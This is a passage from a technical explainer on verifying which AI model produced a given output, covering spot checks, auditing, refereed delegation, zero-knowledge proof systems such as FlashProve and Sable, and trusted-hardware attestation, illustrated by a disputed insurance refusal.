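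One random path is unlikely to catch a provider that can cheat in any way. If the provider alters a single neuron in a layer of width N, the path passes through it with probability 1/N. Altering one neuron may be enough to flip a decision. For example, a provider could run Llama 2 correctly and then raise one logit until "refuse" overtakes "pay". The model has 32,000 possible tokens, so a random path would start at the altered logit once in 32,000 attempts on average. The verifier could insist on checking the logits of the deciding word, but the provider could then alter one of the 4,096 neurons in the layer before. The verifier would need about 12,000 independent paths to find that neuron with 95 per cent probability.

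The provider also opens real weights and activations, so a company with a closed model would gradually reveal it. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping the check of the path in a zero-knowledge proof, which should still take much less work than proving the whole run. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a zero-knowledge system covered in the next section, also samples some of a model's matrix multiplications after the commitment and keeps the values hidden.

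### Choosing which layers to check

A verifier might do better by concentrating on the layers that matter most. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) score each layer by how strongly changes in it tend to affect the output, then use a limited number of checks on the highest-scoring layers. For a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, committing and proving added 0.97 per cent to the time of a ten-second run, and verification, which needs no GPU, added 0.12 per cent. In their tests, which included attacks such as adding noise to the weights and swapping words in the prompt, the method detected 96.02 per cent of attacks, compared with 82.59 per cent for TOPLOC.

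A provider that knows the scores could cheat in the neglected layers. Baser and colleagues therefore sometimes replace the preferred selection with a random one, so that every layer has some chance p of inspection. If a share ρ of the numbers in a layer is wrong and the verifier samples k of them, the chance of catching the provider through that layer is at least

p · (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ)

If p is 0.2, one number in 4,096 is wrong and the verifier samples 100, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%, so small changes remain hard to detect even with better targeting. The design also assumes that the verifier has the model's weights, which limits it mainly to open-weight models. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the commitments don't establish where the numbers came from.

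### An auditor who poses as a customer

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) audit a sample of replies. They assume that a provider cheats to save money or to overcharge, and that cheating is worthwhile only if the provider does it often, so an auditor can leave most replies unchecked.

The provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model. During each run it records the logits, or a compressed version of them, and sends the customer a commitment to them with the reply. This takes about 1 kilobyte per token even for the largest open models. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, waits for each reply and its commitment, and only then reveals who it is and demands a proof. By then the provider can no longer swap in a better model.

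The proof doesn't have to show that the provider's numbers were exactly right, which rounding on GPUs would make impossible. The prover runs the full-precision model over the same text, following the recorded tokens so that one early difference can't derail everything after it. At each token it measures the distance between the logits that the provider recorded and those of the full-precision model. The main measure is the *total variation distance*:

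TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where p and q are the two sets of probabilities for the next token. If the full-precision model gives "refuse" 60 per cent and "pay" 40, and the provider's run gave them 52 and 48, the distance is 0.08. The auditor sees how the distances are distributed but learns nothing about the weights. It flags a reply if too many tokens exceed a threshold.

The results for Llama 3 with 70 billion weights were typical.

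| What the provider ran | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model in its normal 16-bit form | 0.017% | Below 0.001% (estimated) |
| The same model compressed to 8 bits | 1.7% | 5.3% to 9.7% |
| A version with 8 billion weights | 11% | 42% to 99% |

The ranges cover three sets of questions. For the other models tested, between 1.3 and 10.3 per cent of 8-bit replies were flagged. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, because Guo and colleagues tested too few honest replies to observe such a rare event.

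A check that misses more than nine compressed replies in ten would be of little use to the kitchen claimant, but it can still detect a provider that cheats often. Guo and colleagues consider an auditor that makes 3,000 checks a day and rejects a provider after more than three flags in one day. If the provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and each check catches only 1 per cent of the bad replies, the auditor has at least a 30 per cent chance of rejecting it each day and would almost certainly do so within a month. This result depends mostly on the assumption that cheating is common. Under the same daily rule, a provider that cheated on 1 per cent of requests would have less than a 1 per cent chance of rejection in a month. The auditor could improve on that by adding up the flags over the whole month.

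Recording and committing to the logits reduced the number of tokens an honest provider could serve by at most 1 per cent. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original reply, so 3,000 proofs take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary replies. A provider with a billion requests a day would hardly notice the extra work, but it would be significant for an insurer that hosted its own model. Guo and colleagues present the method as independent of trusted hardware, yet their prototype made its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the protected hardware but would require more computation.

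The auditor's test inputs must also look real to the provider, because a provider that could recognize them could run the approved model only for the auditor. To audit an insurer's system, for example, the auditor would need to send believable claims, with forms, photographs and plumbers' reports, through the insurer's own account.

The commitments could also help in a single dispute. The insurer would hold a commitment for the March refusal and could demand a proof for that reply, which would probably reveal that a much smaller model had produced it. Guo and colleagues let the provider delete the recorded data if nobody asks for an audit within a set period. For this dispute, that period would have to be longer than eight months. Storage would not be an obstacle, since all 41,203 of the March records would take up about 12 gigabytes at 300 tokens a reply.

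### Two parties and a referee

Random checks are least likely to catch an error when only one step is wrong. *Refereed delegation*, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed in a 2013 paper, finds that step with certainty, but it requires two parties to do the whole computation.

Suppose two companies run the same model on the kitchen claim with the same seed, and one reports "refuse" while the other reports "pay". They started from the same input, so their numbers must first diverge at some step. To find it, a referee asks both for a commitment to their state halfway through. If the commitments match, the divergence began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. The referee repeats this within that half, halving the search each time, so a million steps take about 20 questions. The referee then runs the disputed step to see who was wrong. Anchuri and colleagues include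 a version in which each committed entry contains a hash of all earlier activations, so agreement at one point guarantees agreement on everything before it.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to modern neural networks, where a step is an operation such as multiplying two matrices. One pass through a model contains few enough operations that each company can send a list of hashes, and the referee looks for the first mismatch. If the companies disagree about which operation belongs at that step, the referee consults the model's specification. If they disagree about an input to the operation, a Merkle proof shows which version matches the committed weights or an earlier result that both accepted. The referee has to do arithmetic only when the companies agree on the operation and its inputs but report different results. This takes about a hundredth of the computing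 resources needed to run the model, so the referee could be a regulator with an ordinary computer.

Two honest companies must get identical results, or rounding differences would start disputes and an honest company could be found at fault. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs additions in the same order on different kinds of GPU, whereas the deterministic kernels described earlier guarantee identical results only on matching hardware. RepOps nearly doubled the running time of Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 GPU and more than tripled that of a smaller Llama model on an older T4. It supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. Arun and colleagues put the total computing required, including the second run, at less than ten times that of running the model once.

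An insurer that uses an open-weight model could buy this service today from two hosting companies, if both ran such software. The provider of a closed model would have to share its weights with a rival or an independent laboratory.

### Verifiers who skip the work

The *verifier's dilemma* is that if nearly all replies are honest, a paid verifier can save money by approving everything without checking. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a network where strangers rent out their GPUs to run models and check each other's work.

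A verifier in this network reads the finished text in one parallel pass and recalculates the activations. Wang and colleagues say this takes about 1 per cent of the work of the original run, but in their timings for a model with 7 billion weights, the pass took 33 milliseconds and the original run 1,278, or about 2.6 per cent. Several verifiers each have to run this pass. Every verifier must commit to its own activations before it receives those of the machine it is checking, so it can't copy them. A program on a blockchain then opens random entries and compares them, with some tolerance for rounding. Both sides pay a deposit when they join, and whoever fails the comparison loses it.

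A small committee of verifiers decides by majority whether to accept a reply. If 30 per cent of the verifiers in a large network are dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority about 16 per cent of the time. A machine whose reply is rejected can therefore appeal to a larger committee, and if the appeal succeeds, the verifiers who voted against it lose their deposits. This protection depends on most verifiers in the whole network being honest, which is hard to establish when anyone can join under several names.

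### What a penalty can deter

Anchuri and colleagues accept a low chance of detection for each reply partly because they expect severe penalties to make up for it. Cheating is unprofitable if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. This works well against a provider that saves a fraction of a cent on each of millions of replies, because it has to cheat often and so faces many checks.

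Random checks are less effective against a single valuable lie. Suppose the kitchen floor would cost 9,000 euros to replace, and the insurer persuades the provider to falsify one refusal. If the regulator checks 300 random replies out of 41,203, the penalty would have to exceed 1.2 million euros to deter the fraud. If the claimant could demand a check of her own refusal, and that check would expose the fraud half the time, a penalty above 18,000 euros would be enough. A right to have one's own reply checked can therefore deter this kind of fraud much better than a larger random sample.

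Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude providers that would use extra computing power to cheat. They argue that a provider that only wants to save money gains nothing by inventing better logits, because any cheap way to compute them would itself be a better cheap model, which the provider would simply use. The argument doesn't apply to a provider that wants the model to refuse a particular request. In the published algorithm, the provider also draws the random number that determines the tokens, so it could keep drawing until the model refused.

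Penalties also have to be collectable. Wang and colleagues make participants wait to withdraw their deposits so that pending disputes can finish. For the kitchen claim, that wait would have to last at least from March to November. Penalties also can't deter accidents such as the compiler bug of August 2025, which nobody at Anthropic chose, though a spot check against a correct version of the software could have revealed it.

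### When one honest party is enough

Refereed delegation needs only one honest party, whose answer the referee always accepts. If every party is dishonest and their answers differ, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining false answer. If they all agree on a false answer, the referee accepts it because there is no dispute to resolve.

The insurer would normally choose and pay both companies, so it could pick two that want to keep its business. Arun and colleagues call for a large pool of companies that are unlikely to collude or share a data centre, and for payments that make joining disputes worthwhile. A regulator could help by assigning the second company at random after the first has committed to its answer.

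Two honest companies can also make the same mistake. The vLLM bug that dropped a marker from Kimi K2's prompts would have affected any two hosts that used the same release and template. Their results could have matched bit for bit, in which case the referee would not have been told of any problem.

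## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced an output

Refereed delegation fails if every company that runs the model reports the same false answer. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on any company being honest. The provider proves that it ran the committed model correctly, and anyone can check the proof years later without having the weights or rerunning the model.

### The claim being proved

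*Sable*, a November 2026 paper about one such proof system, states the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

In the kitchen dispute, W is the approved model's weights, and the provider published a commitment to them in January. The input x contains the claimant's documents, the policy wording and the system prompt. The seed r fixes the random choices, and y is the refusal. F is the whole procedure that turns W, x and r into a reply, including the rules for picking tokens and for stopping. The verifier has the commitment, x, r and y, but not W.

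Without the stopping rule, the beginning of any valid reply would also be a valid reply. The provider could shorten "We refuse the claim unless the plumber confirms the date" to "We refuse the claim" and still have a proof.

The proof has to be *sound*, meaning that a provider can get a false claim accepted only with a stated, tiny probability. To protect a closed model, it also has to be *zero-knowledge*, meaning that it reveals nothing about W. Sable is sound but not zero-knowledge.

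The provider can make the proof after the reply is finished. The provider runs the model once over the input and the reply together, then proves that this pass was computed correctly and that each token of the reply follows from it.

### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime p, so counting starts again at 0 after p − 1. These numbers form a *finite field*. Modulo 17, for example, 5 × 7 equals 1, because 35 is one more than 2 × 17.

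Additions and multiplications become equations directly, but rounding takes an extra step. To prove that 23 divided by 4 and rounded down is 5, the provider also supplies the remainder, 3. The proof must show that 23 = 4 × 5 + 3 and that the remainder is between 0 and 3. Without the second condition, the provider could claim that the answer is 4, since 23 = 4 × 4 + 7.

Modular arithmetic gives a provider another way to cheat. For example, 5 × 7 = 1 is false in ordinary arithmetic but true modulo 17. The designers therefore have to show that no number in the calculation gets large enough to wrap around. The largest sums in Sable's linear layers add up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers and come to less than 540 million, well below its prime of about 2.1 billion.

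The provider has to commit to the numbers that these equations connect. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Sable commits to about 117 billion numbers, including 34 billion for the weights.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a verifier check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose the provider claims that A times B is C:

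```
A = 1  2      B = 5  6      C = 19  22
    3  4          7  8          43  50
```

The example uses ordinary numbers, but the steps are the same modulo a prime.

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2. The first says how to mix rows: take 1 − 3 = −2 times the top row and add 3 times the bottom row. The second says how to mix columns: take 1 − 2 = −1 times the left column and add 2 times the right.
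2. Mixing the rows of A gives (7, 8), and mixing the columns of B gives (7, 9). If C is correct, mixing both its rows and its columns must give 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 121, and it does.
3. The provider now has to prove that the sum is 121. It writes the two terms as values of one polynomial, g(k) = (7 + k)(7 + 2k) = 49 + 21k + 2k². The first term is g(0) = 49 and the second is g(1) = 72. The provider sends g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 121.
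4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 204. The provider must show that the two factors at this point, 12 and 17, really come from A and B. Since 12 × 17 = 204, the check succeeds.

Suppose the provider had changed the 19 in C to 20. The mixture of C would then be 123, so the provider would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 123, such as 50 + 21k + 2k². At 5 this polynomial gives 205, but the true factors give 204. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than two points, so the verifier would miss the change only if it happened to pick one of those points. Sable draws these random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

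The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the sum, because each round halves the number of terms. A sum of 5,120 terms, the width of the 32-billion-weight model, takes 13 rounds.

At the end, the verifier needs only one number from each matrix. If B contains weights, the provider opens the weight commitment to prove that B's number, 17, is right. If A contains activations, its number, 12, becomes a claim about the previous layer, which the provider proves in the same way. The provider repeats this for each layer back to the input, which the verifier already has.

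### Lookup tables

Some steps in a model, such as exponentials and square roots, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. The proof system replaces them with tables of rounded values. A table for 1,024 × e⁻ˣ would contain the pairs (0, 1024), (1, 377), (2, 139) and so on. The provider then has to prove that every pair it used is in the table.

One method first turns each pair into a single number by multiplying the second entry by a random number and adding the first. Call the numbers that the provider used aᵢ, the numbers in the table v, and the number of times the provider used each one m(v). If every aᵢ is in the table, then for any Z

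Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σᵥ m(v)/(Z − v)

If the provider used the false pair (1, 400), the left side would contain a fraction with no counterpart on the right. The two sides would then differ for almost every Z, so checking the equation at one random Z is enough.

If the provider used the same false pair exactly p times, its fractions would add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, and the equation would not detect the false pair. A 4,096-token proof in Sable involves 108 billion lookups, many more than p, so the system splits them into 103 groups that are each smaller than p.

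### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the steps above, the verifier sends random numbers while the provider is making the proof, so the proof would be useless to a claimant who only learns of it afterward. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* removes the need for the verifier to take part by having the provider compute each random number as a hash of everything it has sent so far. The provider can't choose its messages to suit the random numbers, because changing a message changes the numbers that follow. A verifier can recompute the same hashes later.

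A provider can still keep changing its messages in the hope of lucky numbers. This seriously weakens a spot check that misses one cheat in twenty, but here each attempt is much less likely to succeed. *Sable* puts the chance at about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so even a provider that made 2⁶⁰ attempts would have about one chance in nine trillion of succeeding.

### What proofs have cost

Proving a computation takes far more work than doing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons. GPUs are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value and lookup, encode and hash all of this data, and often move it on and off the GPU because it doesn't fit there.

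zkLLM, an early system for large models, combined sumcheck with lookup tables and took about 13 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model. *zkGPT* proved one pass of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in about 22 seconds without a GPU. DeepProve and zkAgent prove a whole generated reply at once, so they don't have to prove the growing text again for every new token.

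The figures below come from Xia and colleagues for the first five systems and from accounts of FlashProve and Sable for the last two, converted to tokens per second.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 1.5 | Server processor |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | Server processor |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 3.3 | Server processor |
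| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 | One H100 GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 111 | One H100 GPU |

These numbers give only a rough idea of progress, because the systems offer different levels of security, some figures count every token the model read while others count only those it wrote, and the Attestable figure comes from a company's blog. DeepProve's speed also fell by half on Gemma 3, a model with only 270 million weights. Still, the improvement since zkLLM is large. *Sable* reports that its prover needs 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM, partly because it runs on newer hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a talk on the shrinking gap by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois. According to the page,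 real-time proofs for the most capable models are becoming plausible in the coming years.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, open-source software that its researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) is motivated by two dangers: a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the reply on its way to the user. A regulator could also use proofs of which model produced an output to check that a company serves only approved models.

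The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and each client downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment. The provider then makes a separate proof for each request. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes the system's speed to three choices.

- Llama 4 Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. FlashProve's work grows with the roughly 17 billion weights in use and not with all 400 billion.
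- The prover handles finished requests in batches. It proves 17 tokens per second for one request at a time and 111 for a batch of 24, which takes about 3 minutes and 40 seconds.
- It loads the weights one part at a time from the computer's main memory, so a single 80-gigabyte GPU is enough. The computer also needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

The proof for a 1,024-token request, the longest the system accepts, is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, with no GPU. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with vLLM, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the baseline was the time vLLM takes to read existing text. Writing text is slower, so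 the ratio for a long reply would probably be lower.

FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve only a limited number of proofs before it has to be replaced. *Sable* gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

#### What one proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token. It shows that the stated token is the committed model's highest-scoring next token for a text of up to 1,024 tokens. *Sable* describes an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than the highest score. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

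Proving a single token can be the right choice when the parties dispute only that token, as when the insurer's model must write "refuse" or "pay" after "Decision:". But in the earlier example, random sampling would produce "pay" about 40 per cent of the time without any tampering, even though "refuse" had the higher score, and FlashProve's default check could never confirm a "pay" output. An insurer that wants such proofs should therefore use greedy decoding for that word.

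Proving a whole 300-token refusal this way would need 300 default proofs, which would take a GPU about 48 minutes and fill 5.6 gigabytes. The claim form, plumber's report, policy wording and instructions would probably exceed 1,024 tokens anyway. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of the system as "intermediate progress", which is fair.

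#### Machine-checked proofs of the protocol

A design mistake in a proof system could let a provider prove false statements. The FlashProve team therefore used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument, to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge and that it accepts honest proofs. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast C++ verifier on every test proof.

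Pogorelec points out that FlashProve exists in three versions, in the paper, in Lean and in the running code, and that Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they match the paper's claims. The prover has no formal checks. An error in the prover shouldn't lead a correct verifier to accept a false statement, but it could make the proofs leak information about the weights, so the provider has more reason than the claimant to audit it.

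### Sable

Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai developed Sable, a system that proves a whole reply, including every token, the stopping rule and any random sampling. For one request of 4,096 tokens to Qwen2.5-32B, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Four such requests in one proof took 253 seconds, and one request of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. Adding random sampling made no measurable difference to the time.

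Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times, relative to running an integer version of the model on Sable's own software. The overhead is about 90 times relative to SGLang with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which is closer to what a commercial service would use. That falls within FlashProve's range of 72 to 94, so the two systems have broadly similar overheads, though they ran different models on different hardware.

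Sable's main weakness is that each proof reveals a different random selection of the model's committed weights. *Sable* estimates that someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct every weight. At 41,203 requests a month, a provider that gave the insurer a proof of every reply would reveal all its weights in about two weeks. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

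The proofs are also large, at 134.8 mebibytes for the 4,096-token request, though one processor core can check such a proof in 19 seconds. Solberg plans to shrink them with a second proof, which would show that the first one passes verification. This second layer could also hide the weights, but most of it doesn't exist yet.

For the kitchen claim, Sable would still be the better match if the insurer used an open-weight model. The whole request would probably fit, the claimant could supply the random value behind the seed, and nobody could cut off the end of the refusal. Sable would also guarantee, as activation fingerprints can't, that a refusal typed by an employee would fail unless it happened to match exactly what the model would have produced.

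### The model in the proof and the model in service

FlashProve and Sable both prove an *integer version* of a model, which replaces floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers and tables. A proof needs a function that always gives the same result for the same input, which ordinary floating-point serving doesn't guarantee. Commercial services run the floating-point model, so a valid proof may concern a substitute for the model that customers use.

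*Sable* reports how often the substitutes' highest-scoring token differed from that of the 16-bit floating-point model on passages from Wikipedia. FlashProve's differed at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, it differed at 13.7 per cent.

Despite these differences, Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a large set of exam questions and within 1.7 on school mathematics problems. FlashProve's developers ran no such tests. But a claimant's dispute is about particular words. A disagreement rate of 6.8 per cent would mean about 20 differing tokens in a 300-token refusal. The real number would probably be lower, because a model's own replies are more predictable than Wikipedia articles. But even one disagreement would prevent an exact proof and make an honest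 provider look as if it had something to hide.

A provider can avoid this by serving the integer version to its customers, so that the proof and the service use the same function, as Sable requires. This also makes old results easier to reproduce, because integer arithmetic gives the same answer on any computer that works correctly. However, the integer version loses some accuracy and speed. Sable's serving software took 1.86 seconds to read a 4,096-token request and write 16 tokens, compared with roughly 1.1 seconds for SGLang.

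The alternative is to keep the floating-point service and accept replies that are nearly as likely under the integer version, as FlashProve's optional setting does. This helps an honest provider but leaves the same gap at near ties as Token-DiFR. Each failed proof also reveals a little about the hidden numbers inside the model, because whether the proof succeeds depends on them. *FlashProve-Next* argues that an attacker who made enough requests could exploit any failure rate above zero.

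### Native arithmetic with tolerances

FlashProve-Next is the work of Liang Song, an independent researcher, and not of Anthropic, despite its name. It proves the floating-point computation that the service actually performed, allowing for rounding.

The service runs as usual, while extra software records the numbers that pass between parts of the model. After the reply, the prover commits to this record, and a hash selects a random sample of calculations. For each one, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within a permitted distance of that result. Because each check starts from recorded numbers, rounding errors can't build up from layer to layer. The weights, the system prompt and any hidden reasoning stay secret.

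In tests on five models, none of the 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations from honest runs failed the check. Compressing the weights put at least 68 per cent of the computation outside the tolerances.

In exchange, the guarantee is much weaker. A valid proof shows only that the share of bad computation and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule are below public thresholds, both 0.5 by default. *FlashProve-Next* states that a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still have its proofs accepted.

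Song chose these thresholds to catch providers that switch models to save money. Substituting a smaller model makes nearly every calculation wrong, and mixing two models to stay under the threshold would require keeping both in memory. Stricter thresholds are possible but make proving slower.

| Threshold | Calculations and tokens sampled | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 times |
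| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Even the strictest of these would barely help the kitchen claimant, because changing "pay" to "refuse" affects only one token, a third of one per cent of a 300-token reply. Song states that the system does not protect against such tampering, or against a provider that keeps trying new random values until it gets a reply it likes.

Tolerances also let a provider save computation on long texts by ignoring earlier tokens that have very little influence, because the result may differ by no more than rounding would. In Song's tests on a small model, this could have saved 12–15 per cent of the computation at about 4,000 tokens and 34–55 per cent at 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more number for each step reduced the possible savings to 6–8 per cent at the shorter length and 19–37 per cent at the longer ones.

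The system is also at an earlier stage than the other two. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song hasn't yet proved that the fastest version is zero-knowledge.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A perfect Sable proof for the March refusal would show the regulator that the integer model behind the commitment produces exactly this refusal from this input and seed. The regulator would no longer have to trust the provider about the computation, but several other things could still be wrong.

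Like a log entry, the proof can't show that the refusal is right, or that x is genuine and contains everything the claimant sent. The claimant has to compare x with her own papers, so somebody has to show her x. Sable requires the verifier to have the entire sequence of tokens, including the system prompt, because hiding the beginning of the text would change the claim being proved.

The committed model may not be the one that the regulator's auditors tested. A commitment identifies a set of weights but doesn't show where they came from. Anyone can recompute the commitment to an open-weight model from the published files. For a closed model, the auditors have to confirm the commitment while they have access to the weights. They also have to test the integer version, because it picks a different word from the ordinary model at one position in fifteen, which makes an audit of the ordinary model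 weaker evidence about it.

The comparison has to cover tables and settings as well as weights. Sable, for instance, looks up exponentials in a table, and changing the table would change the model. *Sable* therefore requires a public registry with a hash of all such tables and settings, and warns that the provider must never be the source of that hash.

A proof also doesn't show when anyone ran the model. The equation it proves holds at any time, so a provider could prove a refusal that nobody ever received, or prove the model's reply to an input written in November. To connect the proof to the decision in March, the verifier needs a log entry from March that contains hashes of the same input and output, with a timestamp from a third party.

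### Proving every reply or only disputed ones

If proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving it, a provider that proved every reply would need that many extra GPUs for each one that serves customers. Proving one reply in a hundred would add 72 to 94 per cent to its computing bill, and proving one in a thousand would add 7 to 9 per cent.

The calculation is different for a single insurer that runs an open-weight model. At Sable's price, proving all 41,203 March requests would cost about 2,600 dollars if each was 4,096 tokens long, much less than the 9,000 euros for one kitchen floor. Two GPUs could do the work within the month. The proofs would take up nearly 6 terabytes, and checking them all would take one processor core nine days. An insurer could reasonably accept this for decisions worth thousands of euros. Combining several claims into one proof would save money,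 but whoever checked it would need to see all of those claims. This would suit a regulator but not the claimants.

Most providers will find it more practical to prove disputed replies on demand. A proof of the kitchen refusal would take a minute and a half and cost a few cents. The provider can't know in March which customers will complain in November, so it has to treat every reply as one it may have to prove.

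This works only if the provider committed to the model before the reply, the log entry from March is complete, and someone has kept the weights and the full text. The provider must also serve the same model that the system can prove, because a reply honestly computed in floating point may have no exact integer proof.

Producing proofs only on request does not help people who never complain. A claimant who believes a false refusal has no reason to ask for a proof, and those least able to fight a refusal may be the least likely to ask. A regulator should therefore also demand proofs for a random sample of replies. Even a small sample would show whether the provider's proving software works and whether the provider has kept the data it promised to keep.

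The rules must also cover missing proofs. A provider that could withhold a proof without consequences would do so whenever it had cheated. The simplest rule is to treat a missing proof as a failed one, but Sable can't prove some honest runs. Its integer version has no defined result if an intermediate number grows too large. With an open-weight model, the claimant's expert can run the integer version and confirm that a number grew too large. With a closed model, an independent laboratory that holds the weights would have to do this.

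## Signed statements from trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof takes dozens of times as much computing as generating the reply it covers, and usually works only for an integer version of the model. A signature from the machine that ran the model takes far less computing and works for the ordinary floating-point version, but the verifier has to trust the company that made the chips and whoever houses the machine.

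### How a chip reports what it is running

A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed-off area of a computer where the computer's owner cannot read or change a running program. It produces evidence in five steps.

1. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The operating system, and any administrator who controls it, can see only encrypted data.
2. As software loads into the environment, the processor hashes each piece and adds it to a running value, m ← H(m, H(next piece)). The final m is the *measurement*. A single changed byte in the software would change it.
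3. The chip holds a secret signing key, and the chip's maker has issued a certificate for the matching public key.
4. A verifier sends a random number, called a *nonce*. The chip returns a signed report, σ = Sign(m, nonce). This report is an *attestation*.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the maker's certificate, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares m with the value published for the approved software.

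Without the nonce, a provider could keep presenting an old report after replacing the software. But in November the kitchen claimant can't request a report from March, so she depends on one that someone requested at the time, and she needs an outside timestamp to show how old it is. Whoever stores the report should also store the maker's certificates and list of revoked keys from the same day, because both change.

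### Adding the GPU

Large language models run mainly on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so protecting the processor alone isn't enough. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Intel and Nvidia extend the protection to GPUs. Intel's TDX isolates a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's confidential mode starts the GPU in a protected state and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the processor. On servers with several GPUs, it also encrypts traffic between the GPUs. The verifier checks one report on the virtual machine and another on the GPU.

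Estimates of how much this slows a model vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that an H100 GPU processed 4 to 8 per cent less text, with smaller losses for large batches and long inputs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on a machine rented from Google Cloud. The first token took 22 per cent longer with a 7-billion-weight model and 28 per cent longer with a 30-billion-weight one. Throughput fell by 15 and 17.5 per cent respectively. The paper gives these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it calculates them relative to the slower, protected run.

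Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, found that the slowdown from hardware protection can depend mostly on software settings. On Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, well-configured services lost 1 to 3 per cent of their performance, while some standard configurations lost 30 to 40 per cent. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the processor sends to the GPU. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of generation, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one reduced this to 1.04 times. Even the largest of these slowdowns is small compared with the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof.

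The Google Cloud and B200 tests measured speed, not security. Secure Boot, which stops a machine from starting with unapproved software, was switched off in the Google Cloud test.

### From a machine to a single refusal

An attestation of the machine shows only that the approved program was running, and that program may have processed thousands of inputs the same day. To provide evidence about one output, the program has to hash the model, the input and the output and sign the hashes together. It can create a signing key inside the sealed environment and have the chip attest to the public key. The verifier then checks that the record of the run was signed with the attested key, and that the chip attested to the key together with the program's measurement.

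Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system of this kind. They wanted several parties to be able to put questions to a model about data that they refuse to show each other. Their program makes three linked signatures:

σ_M = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

σ_in = Sign(H(input), nonce)

σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), nonce)

Here π is the system prompt and y is the output. Because the third signature covers the first two, nobody can later pair the output with a different model or input. If the insurer in the kitchen dispute produced a version of the input without the plumber's report, that version's hash would not match σ_in, and a new σ_in would not match σ_inf.

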